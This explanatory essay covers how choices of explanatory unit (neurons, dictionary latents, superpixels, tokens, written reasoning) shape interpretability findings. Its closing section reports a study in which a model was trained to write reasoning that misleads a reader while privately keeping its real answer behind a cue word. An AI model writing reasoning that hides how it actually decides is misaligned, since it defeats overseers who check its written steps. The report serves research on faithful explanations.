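# How Units of Explanation Build In Assumptions About What AI Models Represent

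## What a unit of explanation is and what it assumes

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained models produce their outputs. Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic on lists of numbers. People design the training procedure, but training sets the values used in the arithmetic, often billions of them, so there is no written design that gives the reasons for an output. To explain an output, a researcher has to divide the process into parts and say what each part contributed. The unit of explanation is the kind of part the researcher uses, such as a patch of an image, a word in a question, a single number inside the network, or an entry in a dictionary that a second network has learned.

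An explanation can attribute a model's behavior only to the parts on its list. Whoever chooses that list assumes something about what the model represents, and in what form, before running any experiment.

### One answer, four explanations

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The simplest explanation identifies which words affected the answer. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes the answer to "Sacramento", so the word "Dallas" mattered. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), methods of this kind show which inputs matter, not how the model processes them. The word swap does not show whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised a similar sentence.

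In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate part of Haiku's internal computation. This network has a dictionary of 30 million entries, only a few of which are active on any one text. The researchers labelled entries by reading passages that activated them, then gathered the relevant ones into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In their explanation, the Dallas group activates the Texas group, and Texas together with "capital" leads to "Austin".

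Lindsey and colleagues then tested the chain on Haiku itself. Inhibiting the Dallas group made the model give other state capitals, and inhibiting "say a capital" made it give completions that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas entries and activated California entries instead, the model answered "Sacramento", although the text still contained "Dallas". This is good evidence for a Texas step. But this prompt is one of the method's successes, and they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even here, they found a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

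Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied nearly the same question in a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They attributed the model's answers to neurons, the single numbers that the network itself computes, and used no learned dictionary. An automatic procedure selected 257 neurons. From these, the researchers chose by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups matching those found in Haiku. Suppressing the Texas group again produced the capitals of other states. The agreement is striking, though somewhat less so because the researchers knew the earlier categories when they chose the 23 neurons.

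*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives a fourth version, which traces the Dallas prompt through Google's Gemma-2 2B. It attributes the answer to signals that pass between positions in the text. One signal matches "state" with "containing", and a later one, at the word "is", picks up geographic associations from "Dallas".

These explanations cover three models, so some of their differences may come from the models themselves. But the explanations also use different kinds of units. Words are part of the input, neurons are part of the network, and the dictionary entries exist only in the imitation that the researchers trained.

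### The parts of a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token position at one layer is called an activation. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their results to a running sum called the residual stream.

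A neuron is one number in such a list. This definition leaves open which list to use, because an MLP computes a hidden list before its output list. In a test of subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about a hundredth as many neurons to account for the model's behaviour when they used the hidden list instead of the output list.

A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the numbers in an activation. For an activation a and a direction v, both with d numbers, the strength of the direction is

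v · a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v_d a_d.

A single neuron is the special case of a direction where one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues stress in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal units in neural networks, that researchers can go through neurons one at a time but need an outside tool, such as a classifier or a learned dictionary, to find other useful directions. The tool adds its own assumptions.

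Researchers test a candidate part by changing it and watching the output. If z is the part, z₁ its natural value on input x, and m some measure of the output (for instance, how strongly the model favours "Austin"), the effect of forcing z to another value z₂ is

m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes. In an ablation, z₂ is usually zero or the part's average over many texts. Zero is simpler, but it can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Steering adds a direction instead, replacing a with a + αv, where α sets the strength. Multiplying a group of neurons by some factor, which is what Arora and colleagues did to the Texas group, amounts to steering along a direction confined to those neurons. A circuit is a set of such parts together with the influences between them.

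### Concepts, features and units

Concepts, features and units are easy to confuse. A concept is a category that a person can name and recognise, such as Texas. A feature is a property that the model itself represents and may use. A unit is whatever the analyst gives credit to. An explanation reads most naturally when all three match, and many of the problems with explanations come from assuming that they do.

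The concepts people understand may not match the distinctions a model uses. A model may rely on a distinction that people have no word for. Barez and colleagues use "concept" broadly enough to include such cases, and they note that most research sticks to concepts people readily understand. An analyst may also be able to decode a concept from an activation even though the model doesn't use that concept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate this with refusals. If an activation predicts whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. Changing the activation and seeing the refusal rate change is stronger evidence, but it still doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.

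Joshi and colleagues list four kinds of object that researchers call "features": individual neurons, linear directions, entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit. Each usage assumes something different about what makes a part interpretable. Lindsey and colleagues concede that their own notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". Barez and colleagues define a feature broadly as a geometric structure among a model's activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. They add that a structure found this way may be only one of several that the model has for the same concept. Different dictionaries can also decompose the same activity, so *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats dictionary entries as underdetermined. It is safer to keep "feature" for what the model has, and to call a dictionary entry a latent until someone shows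 that it matches a feature.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use a philosophical distinction between the vehicle of a representation, the internal thing that carries it, and its content, what it is about. For the Texas step in Llama, the vehicle is a pair of neurons and the content is supposed to be Texas. Finding a vehicle does not establish its content. The "Dallas" group in the same model also has two neurons, but the automatic description of one is mainly about Houston, and that of the other is about various places in Texas. "Dallas" is a fair name for what the pair does on this prompt, but a poor account of what either neuron represents in general. Philosophers have long asked what makes a vehicle represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things, and their theories give different answers.

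### What a good set of units would need

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, try to spell out when a set of units is fit for explanation. Their main subject is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary, but the framework applies to any unit. Take a set C of concepts that matter for understanding the model and a set U of units. Ideally, the two sets pair off exactly. That gives four criteria, and a fifth comes from the limits of human readers:

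- Each concept has one unit, so that no two units duplicate each other.
- Each unit has one concept. Formally, the mapping from C to U is injective: two different concepts never land on the same unit.
- Every concept has a unit.
- No unit goes unused.
- Only a few units are active on any one input, since nobody can follow an explanation with a thousand terms.

The neurons in the Dallas example do badly on several of these criteria. Texas has two neurons, the neurons in the "Dallas" group seem to be used for other places too, and 257 neurons is a lot to explain a one-word answer. Zhang and Wang expect neurons to fail on the second criterion because models appear to store more features than they have neurons (the superposition hypothesis). A learned dictionary avoids that limit in principle, but when Zhang and Wang scored over 600 trained dictionaries, the most heavily used latents tended to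 be less cleanly tied to one concept than the rest.

Zhang and Wang openly state the framework's large assumption that the set of concepts is fixed in advance, at a fixed level of detail. Suppose one unit responds to every US state. The unit passes if the list of concepts contains "US state", but fails if the list contains each state separately, even though the model is the same. The right number of units in a dictionary also depends on the number of concepts, because some concepts will be missing or share a unit if there are too few units, and some units will be unused or duplicate others if there are too many. But Zhang and Wang write that one could infer a real model's true concepts only if the dictionary were already close to the right size and its entries were fine or coarse enough for people to check. This is close to circular. The criteria are useful for comparing dictionaries once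 someone has chosen a level of detail, but they can't be used to choose that level. Williams and colleagues doubt that any correct level exists.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

Even a tidy set of units can give a false account of how a model works. Consider two procedures for the Dallas question:

- Procedure A: find the state that contains the city, then give that state's capital.
- Procedure B: find the city in a stored list, then give the capital written beside it.

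Procedures A and B both return "Austin" for Dallas, and they agree on every city in the list. If a model runs B and a researcher explains it by A, the explanation has behavioural faithfulness because it predicts the right outputs, but it lacks mechanistic faithfulness because its steps are not the model's steps. The procedures differ when a city is missing from the list or when someone intervenes on the state. Replacing Texas with California changes the answer under A, while B has no state to replace. In Haiku the replacement worked, so A describes at least part of what happens, but the shortcut means that A is incomplete.

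Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the stricter standard explanatory faithfulness. It requires the values that an explanation predicts at each layer to closely match the model's actual activations there, over a given range of inputs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adopts the same standard. The name "mechanistic faithfulness" comes from work on networks that imitate a model's layers. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which produce the same ordered list by different methods. In his account, the danger arises when units describe how the model computes rather than what an activation contains. An imitation that gets the right results by a different method from the model's may diverge from it on unfamiliar inputs, where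 a safety reviewer would most want to rely on the imitation.

Looking inside a model doesn't by itself secure the stricter kind. A common score for circuits keeps the chosen parts, replaces all the others with their average values, and computes

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that every part is at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone restores the model's full preference for the right answer. Arora and colleagues came close to 1 on subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons. The parts are internal, but the score compares outputs, so it supports the claim that these neurons suffice for the behaviour. It says much less about whether the labels on them describe the steps correctly.

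### Four questions to put to any unit

The assumptions behind a choice of unit come out under four questions.

1. **What must exist for this unit to be a real part of the model?** Neurons certainly exist, so the assumption there is that each has a job of its own that one can describe. A latent exists in the dictionary, and the assumption is that the model has a feature to match.

2. **How do the parts combine?** Many methods hand out credit as if contributions simply add up. But "Austin" depends on Texas and on "capital" together. Suppose that removing either one destroys the answer completely. Ablating them one at a time then gives each all the credit, 200 per cent in total. A method that forces the shares to sum to 100 per cent might give each half, although neither can do half the work alone.

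3. **Who fixes the list?** The developers choose the vocabulary of tokens, and the network's architecture settles the neurons. For a direction computed from labelled examples, an analyst names the concept first. An SAE learns its own entries, but someone still chooses how many.

4. **What observation would reveal a mismatch?** If no result could count against a unit, its success means little. The Llama study has a good example of a result that does count. Arora and colleagues sorted six neurons into a group labelled "state", all with high attribution scores and sensible descriptions. When they strengthened or suppressed the other five groups, the model's top answer changed. When they did the same to "state", it stayed the same. Perhaps other parts of the network do the same work and made up the difference, or perhaps the label describes the text that activates these neurons and not what they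 contribute to the answer.

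## Superpixels as the parts of an image

An image classifier takes a grid of pixels and outputs a probability for each category it has learned, such as "husky" or "wolf". A single pixel means little to a person, so explanations of these models often use superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. The best-known method that uses them is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

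### How LIME explains one prediction

With the default settings that Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) describe in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, LIME explains a photograph in five steps:

1. Split the image into superpixels. The default algorithm, Quickshift, groups pixels that are close in both position and colour.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, a coin flip for every superpixel decides whether it stays visible or disappears under a flat patch of its own average colour.
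3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its probability for the category of interest.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from the list of visible superpixels. Copies that resemble the original count for more.
5. Read off the coefficients and highlight the superpixels with the largest positive ones, usually five.

Let zᵢⱼ be 1 if superpixel j is visible in copy i and 0 if not, let yᵢ be the classifier's output on that copy, and let πᵢ be the copy's weight. Leaving aside a small correction term, step 4 finds the coefficients β that minimise

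Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − β₁zᵢ₁ − … − β_d zᵢ_d)².

Explaining a prediction by highlighting superpixels can work well. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 people some of its predictions. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

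LIME works well for snow because snow forms large pale patches, separate from the animal. The method makes three assumptions, each of which can fail separately: that each piece of evidence lies inside one connected region, that the contributions of regions add up, and that masking a region removes what it showed.

### Two regions and four images

Suppose an image has two regions, left and right, and the classifier outputs either 1 or 0. Each region can be visible or masked, so there are four possible copies of the image, and all get equal weight. A region's coefficient is then the average output with the region visible minus the average output with it masked.

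| What the classifier needs | Neither visible | Left only | Right only | Both visible | Coefficient of each region | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| At least one region | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Exactly one region | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the classifier that needs both regions, the average output is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 with the left region visible and 0 with it masked, so the coefficient is 0.5. The best constant is β₀ = −0.25, and the linear model predicts −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 for the four copies. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the squared errors sum to 0.25. The outputs' squared distances from their own mean sum to 0.75, so the fit explains 1 − 0.25/0.75 = 2/3 of the variance.

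LIME gives the same region coefficients to a classifier that needs both regions and one that needs at least one. Only the intercept β₀ differs, and LIME's highlighted picture doesn't show it. For a classifier that needs exactly one of the two regions, both coefficients are 0, as if neither region mattered, although switching either region on or off always flips the output.

Now merge the two regions into one. The classifier that needs both outputs 1 when the merged region is visible and 0 when it isn't, so the coefficient is 1 and the fit is perfect. The classifier that needs exactly one outputs 0 either way, and its dependence on the image vanishes from the data altogether. The classifiers are the same as before. Only the segmentation has changed. (The same arithmetic applies when the parts are words in a prompt.)

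Garreau and Mardaoui proved a more general version for a simple detector that outputs 1 when every pixel of some shape is bright. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0. If the shape crosses p superpixels, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1), provided that LIME doesn't weight copies close to the original too heavily. Even a sliver of the shape crossing into a second superpixel lowers the coefficient from 1 to about 0.5. Garreau and Mardaoui find the result reassuring because the irrelevant superpixels still get about 0, and so still rank below the relevant ones. But a shape that crosses five superpixels gives each of them only about 1/16, which is hard to distinguish from the noise in a sample of 1,000 random copies.

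### Scanned documents and their identification codes

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how much segmentation matters on a realistic task. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. They then used LIME to explain the network's predictions on invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confuses.

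They compared Quickshift and SLIC, another common superpixel algorithm, with regions that suit documents better. For some of these they ran text-recognition software and used the boxes it draws around pieces of text. For others they used a plain grid, or boxes with a grid filling the rest of the page. They masked regions in black and scored the explanations in four ways:

- Consistency is the rank correlation between the region scores from repeated runs on the same page. A value of 1 means the same order every time.
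- Fit is the share of variance (R²) that the linear model explains.
- Insertion starts from a masked page and restores regions, most important first. The score is the area under the curve of the classifier's probability, and higher is better.
- Deletion masks regions of the original page in the same order, and lower is better.

| Regions | Consistency | Fit | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
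| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Text boxes do best overall, and Telnoff and colleagues conclude that segmentation is part of the explanation method, not neutral preparation. The results support that conclusion, but they don't show that text boxes help because they match the document's structure. The 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the page's content, gives the most consistent explanations, while text boxes with a fine grid are less consistent than SLIC. Much of the gain in consistency seems to come from having fewer coefficients to estimate.

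Turning the rest of the page into one extra region cuts the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18, probably because the text-boxes-only version never masks the background, so its "fully masked" page still shows the layout. If so, the insertion scores start from different images and aren't strictly comparable. Even the best fit in the table leaves over 40 per cent of the variance unexplained, so adding up regions describes this classifier only roughly, however the regions are drawn.

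Many of the documents carry identification codes that happen to give away the category. This is a known flaw in the collection, and Telnoff and colleagues cite an estimate that the codes affect 25 to 50 per cent of predictions. They checked 60 pages by hand, and on 15 of them the text-box version ranked the code as the most important region. SLIC put the code in its top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39, so an analyst looking at the highlighted regions would not have noticed it. Telnoff and colleagues think SLIC merges the small code with the blank paper around it.

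This comparison starts from pages where the text boxes ranked the code first, so it can't reveal pages where SLIC found the code and the boxes missed it. Earlier work gives better evidence for the text-box results, because it found that classifiers lose a lot of accuracy when the codes are obscured.

An older paper, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019), instead compared segmentation methods by how closely LIME's explanations matched a person's marking of the image. Schallner and colleagues used LIME to explain a malaria classifier's predictions on 85 images of infected blood cells. They took LIME's top superpixel and the area a person had marked as relevant, and divided the overlap by the union. Default Quickshift scored 0.52, tuned Quickshift 0.89, SLIC 0.96 and Compact-Watershed 0.98. But they had tuned every method except default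 Quickshift to agree with the human marking as closely as possible, so the scores measure how well a segmentation can reproduce a person's idea of the evidence. A high score would be misleading if the classifier relied on something else in the image. The ranking also doesn't carry over to other kinds of image, as SLIC's results on documents show.

### What replaces a masked region

Classifiers need a full grid of pixels, so LIME can't remove a region and has to paint something over it. For a classifier that simply adds up weighted pixels, Garreau and Mardaoui worked out exactly how this choice enters the result. The coefficient of superpixel j is

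βⱼ = Σ λᵤ (ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ),

where the sum runs over the pixels u in the superpixel, λᵤ is the classifier's weight on a pixel, ξᵤ is the pixel's original value and ξ̄ᵤ is the value that replaces it. If a region has one uniform colour, replacing it with its average colour changes nothing, and its coefficient is 0 however heavily the classifier relies on it.

Real classifiers show the same problem. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) used a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83 per cent probability. When they replaced every segment but one with its average colour, the probability was still 77 per cent, but it fell to 9 per cent when they used black instead. Average colours leave a blurry version of the picture, with many of its edges intact.

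Sokol and Flach then tested eight ways of colouring the masks on 100 photographs, each cut into between 5 and 40 segments. The average colour hid less than any of the others, and the gap grew with the number of segments, because smaller segments are closer to uniform in colour. The fixed colours all gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring, but using a fixed colour still assumes that the classifier doesn't associate that colour with any category. Air appears black on an X-ray, for instance, so a black mask could look like air.

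*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes a variant of LIME that fills the removed superpixels with realistic content from an image generator. The altered copies of the image look more natural, but the coefficients depend on what the generator produces.

Every choice of segment size also has drawbacks. Large segments can merge a small piece of evidence, such as an identification code, with its surroundings. Small segments split shapes apart, add coefficients to estimate, and make average-colour masks hide less.

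### Evidence that no region contains

Better boundaries could fix the document case, because a code sits in one place, but they can't fix Ribeiro and colleagues' own example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". If any one sepia region is enough for this model, then by the arithmetic above each of 60 regions gets a coefficient of 1/2⁵⁹, which is effectively zero. No patch of the image can stand for "sepia" wherever it appears, though a direction inside the network could in principle.

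Texture used to be the standard example, because of a widely repeated claim that convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, rely mainly on it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* by suppressing one property at a time across the whole image. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when texture was smoothed away, but only 28 per cent when the image was cut into a 6 × 6 grid and the pieces were shuffled, which breaks up local shapes. So local shape matters much more for everyday photographs, and explanations based on regions suit it fairly well. But models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and models for medical images relied more on colour.

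Other evidence is spread across the image and nearly invisible. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 encoders, networks that turn images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. They found traces of file compression, sharpening and camera type in those numbers. Even with 95 per cent of each photograph masked, they could identify the camera's manufacturer over 20 per cent of the time from any encoder trained on captioned images, compared with 11 per cent by guessing. These traces can also change how an image is classified.

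According to *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, a 2022 modelling study, networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, which human experts can't do. The researchers found no specific property of the images that explained this. Later experiments used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an output, to choose areas to hide. Hiding these areas made the predictions less accurate, but the networks could still predict race, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

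### Patterns that people cannot see

The best-known argument that classifiers use such patterns comes from adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these changes often exploit real regularities in the data. They define a feature as any function f of an image x, whether or not a given model represents it. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, where y is +1 or −1 depending on the image's correct category. It is robust if this remains true when an adversary makes the worst possible small change to each image. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images but fails when an adversary changes them.

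"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" shows that classifiers can learn from non-robust features alone. The researchers took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories, and altered each one so slightly that people still saw, say, a dog, while a trained classifier output "cat". They then labelled the altered photograph "cat" and trained a new classifier only on such images. The labels look wrong to a person, but the new classifier was right on 63.3 per cent of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training. In a harder version, each category was always changed to the same wrong one, so everything visible in the training images pointed to the wrong answer, and the new classifier was still right 43.7 per cent of the time.

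A superpixel's coefficient can therefore identify the right region and still mislead people about what the classifier used there. If LIME highlights a dog's ear, people will assume that the classifier recognised an ear, but it may have used a faint pattern in the same pixels. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. That conclusion is too strong for models that use these features only a little, but the experiment does show that highlighting a sensible region is weak evidence that the model used the feature a person would see there.

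Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) later narrowed the claim in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They reproduced the training result but found that some adversarial images instead exploit quirks of one particular trained network. When they flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured images made to exploit such quirks, the network went back to the correct label about 86 per cent of the time. Images from a standard attack kept their wrong label about 95 per cent of the time.

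Other researchers look for the cause inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples at least partly to superposition (representing more features than there are neurons). Training a network on adversarial examples reduces superposition, and Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, offers a reason. In a toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, this training removed exactly the 70 features he had set up as non-robust. But he had made those features 30 times weaker than the others, so their removal isn't very surprising. It is still unknown whether the same happens in real classifiers.

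### Segments that people draw

The natural alternative to relying on colour is to let people, or software that recognises objects, define the regions. Sokol and Flach write that this usually gives better results. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) presents a tool that lets the user outline an object or upload a ready-made outline, then divides the inside and the outside into segments separately. This helps where automatic methods work poorly, for example with zebra stripes, partly hidden objects and many medical scans.

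The tool also lets users edit the colour, shape and position of a region, which addresses the complaint that a highlighted area shows only where the evidence is. Hryniewska and colleagues tried this on a skin-lesion classifier that gave one image a 55 per cent probability of being a common mole. Changing the lesion's colour raised the probability of benign keratosis to 99.8 per cent. Removing the hairs from the image made melanoma the most likely category. The classifier was weak, with about 65 per cent accuracy over seven categories, so the example mainly shows what such edits can uncover.

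When a person draws the segments, they reflect that person's categories. A dermatologist outlines a lesion because dermatologists diagnose lesions, but the classifier may not divide the image that way. Hryniewska and colleagues have a specialist judge which edits ought to change the output. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a classifier is acceptable, but it doesn't show which parts of the image the classifier uses.

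The text boxes in the document study have the same limitation. They exposed the identification codes because the codes are text, and the makers of text-recognition software had already decided that text is what matters on a page. If a classifier relied on a stamp, a punched hole or a dark edge left by the scanner, an explanation made only of text boxes would have no region covering it. Dividing the rest of the page into a fine grid would add one, but in Telnoff and colleagues' tests that lowered consistency from 0.93 to 0.62.

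## Tokens in prompts and in written reasoning

Text is already divided into words, so analysts explaining a language model seem not to need to choose the units themselves. Researchers use tokens in explanations in two ways. They score the tokens of a prompt by their effect on the output, much as LIME scores superpixels. They also read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) as an account of how it reached its answer.

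### Scoring the words of a prompt

The simplest score comes from ablating the input one token at a time, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) calls occlusion. This takes an extra run of the model for every token.

Gradient-based scores are cheaper. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the numbers in a token's initial list. The gradient ∂m/∂eₖ is the rate at which the output measure m changes when eₖ changes slightly. The input-times-gradient method multiplies each number by its gradient, and adding up the products gives the token's score:

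score = Σₖ eₖ · ∂m/∂eₖ.

A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every token, but these describe only the effects of tiny changes to the input. If the model assigns its answer a probability near 1, all the gradients can be close to zero, even for a word whose removal would change the answer. Gradient-Shapley methods reduce this problem by averaging gradients at several points between a baseline input and the real one.

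Words that work together cause a further difficulty. Suppose a model rates the sentiment of "not bad" at +2, "bad" alone at −3, "not" alone at −1 and a blank text at 0. The effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" is already there. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could arrive:

| Word | Effect when added first | Effect when added last | Shapley value |
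|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −1 | 2 − (−3) = +5 | +2 |
| "bad" | −3 | 2 − (−1) = +3 | 0 |

The two values add up to the full rating of +2. (LIME's linear fit gives the same two numbers here if all four versions of the text count equally.) For n words, the general formula is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(words before i, plus i) − v(words before i)],

where v is the output for a given set of words, measured from the blank text, and the sum runs over all n! orders. "Bad" gets exactly zero, although adding it always moves the rating by three points. A reader who sees only the Shapley values could easily conclude that the model ignores the word.

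In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) found the same kind of discrepancy in real models, including recent ones added in later versions of the paper. In one prompt, the model has to choose between Flight A, which costs $200 and takes five hours, and Flight B, which costs $350 and takes two, and answer with a single letter. Mohammadi split the prompt into 49 parts, mostly single words, and replaced missing words with underscores. There were too many possible orders of the parts to try them all, so Mohammadi used 1,000 random ones.

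For Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, the two prices and two travel times together received 11.2 per cent of the credit, ignoring signs. The largest single share went to the "B." at the end of the instruction. When one flight was better on price or travel time and no worse on the other, all four models in the study chose it every time, so the low share doesn't mean that Muse Glimmer can't read the prices.

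The low share comes partly from the averaging, which includes many prompts that are mostly underscores, where a price on its own means little. Removing "$350" from the complete prompt changed the log-odds of "A" (the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's) by 1.50, while its Shapley value was −0.03. Mohammadi therefore reports each word's Shapley value alongside its effect when added first and its effect when removed from the full prompt. The effect of removal from the full prompt seems the most relevant of the three for determining what this particular answer depended on.

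Tests of which scoring method is the most faithful often alter the input according to each method's scores and check how the output changes. But methods spread their scores differently, so one method's altered input may keep more information than another's. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), this difference alone can make a method look more faithful.

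### From words to phrases and sentences

For most methods, the scores of single words don't add up to a score for a phrase, because one word's usefulness may depend on another. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) points out that the Shapley value makes it easy to treat a whole phrase as one part and recalculate, but the phrase's value may differ from the sum of its words' earlier values. Suppose a model answers correctly only when three words are all present. Scored separately, each word gets 1/3 of the credit. If two of them are scored as a phrase, the phrase and the remaining word get 1/2 each, so the pair's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2 even though the model hasn't changed.

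Mohammadi measured the effect of grouping on Qwen 3.8 27B, using sixteen versions of the flight question:

| How the prompt is divided | Parts | Median share of credit for prices and travel times |
|---|---|---|
| Every word separate | 49 | 19.1% |
| Phrases such as "costs $200" | 10 | 40.8% |
| Four values, and everything else as one part | 5 | 64.7% |

A reader might conclude from the top row that the model responds mostly to how the question is worded, and from the bottom row that it responds mostly to the flights. Some of the rise is by definition, because the phrase "costs $200" includes the credit for "costs". Merging all the other words also lets their positive and negative contributions cancel out.

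A sentence in a prompt can greatly change a model's answer and still get little credit in a Shapley calculation. Without an introduction, Google's Gemma 4 12B chose the cheaper flight with a probability of 0.915. When Mohammadi put "You are a consumer." before the question, the probability fell to 0.562, but the sentence received only about 1 per cent of the credit. The share for prices and travel times rose from 21.2 to 33.5 per cent. The sentence seems to act mainly by changing how the model responds to the other words, and the Shapley calculation divides that change among all of them.

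Dividing a prompt into visible words also omits some of the input. Adding four invisible spacing characters after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, which reversed its preferred answer. An explanation made only of visible words cannot attribute this change to the characters that caused it.

### What a score for "Socrates" leaves open

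Even an accurate score for the right word doesn't show which property of the word mattered. Zhang and Wang use the syllogism "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal." Suppose a model judges the argument valid, and the first "Socrates" gets a high score. The model may have used the name's association with a textbook example, or its grammatical role as the subject of a premise. It may also have used the word's place in the argument, where it links that premise to the conclusion, or even its capital letter.

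Removing "Socrates" takes away all of these at once. Gradients and Shapley values don't separate them either, because each gives the token one number.

Replacing the word in different ways can distinguish some of these possibilities. Changing both occurrences to "Plato" alters the name but keeps the grammar and the link. Changing only the first gives "Plato is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal", which keeps the grammar but breaks the link, so the argument is no longer valid. If the model's verdict changes only in the second case, the model probably used the word's place in the argument. But that explanation involves a relation between two tokens, which a list of single tokens doesn't include. Treating each clause as a single part doesn't fix this, since the link is between clauses.

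Zhang and Wang think image patches have less of this problem, because the plausible readings of a patch, such as the shape, colour or texture of a dog's ear, are closely related. That seems somewhat optimistic, because classifiers can learn a lot from patterns people can't see. But a word's possible roles do differ more from one another, and one token often has several at once.

### Reading written reasoning as the explanation

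A sentence in a model's written reasoning can state which role a word played. Reading the written reasoning as an explanation assumes that every important step is written down and that each sentence plays the role in the reasoning that its content suggests. Either assumption can be false while the other is true.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, give a clear example of sentences whose function differs from their literal meaning. They trained Qwen3-235B with a reward for answering maths questions correctly while writing reasoning that would mislead an untrained copy. The model learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and then argue its way to a wrong conclusion. The untrained copy followed the whole argument and was misled, while the trained model used the cue word to go back to its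 first answer. The word "wait" would normally introduce a correction, but here it introduced text that didn't count toward the trained model's answer.

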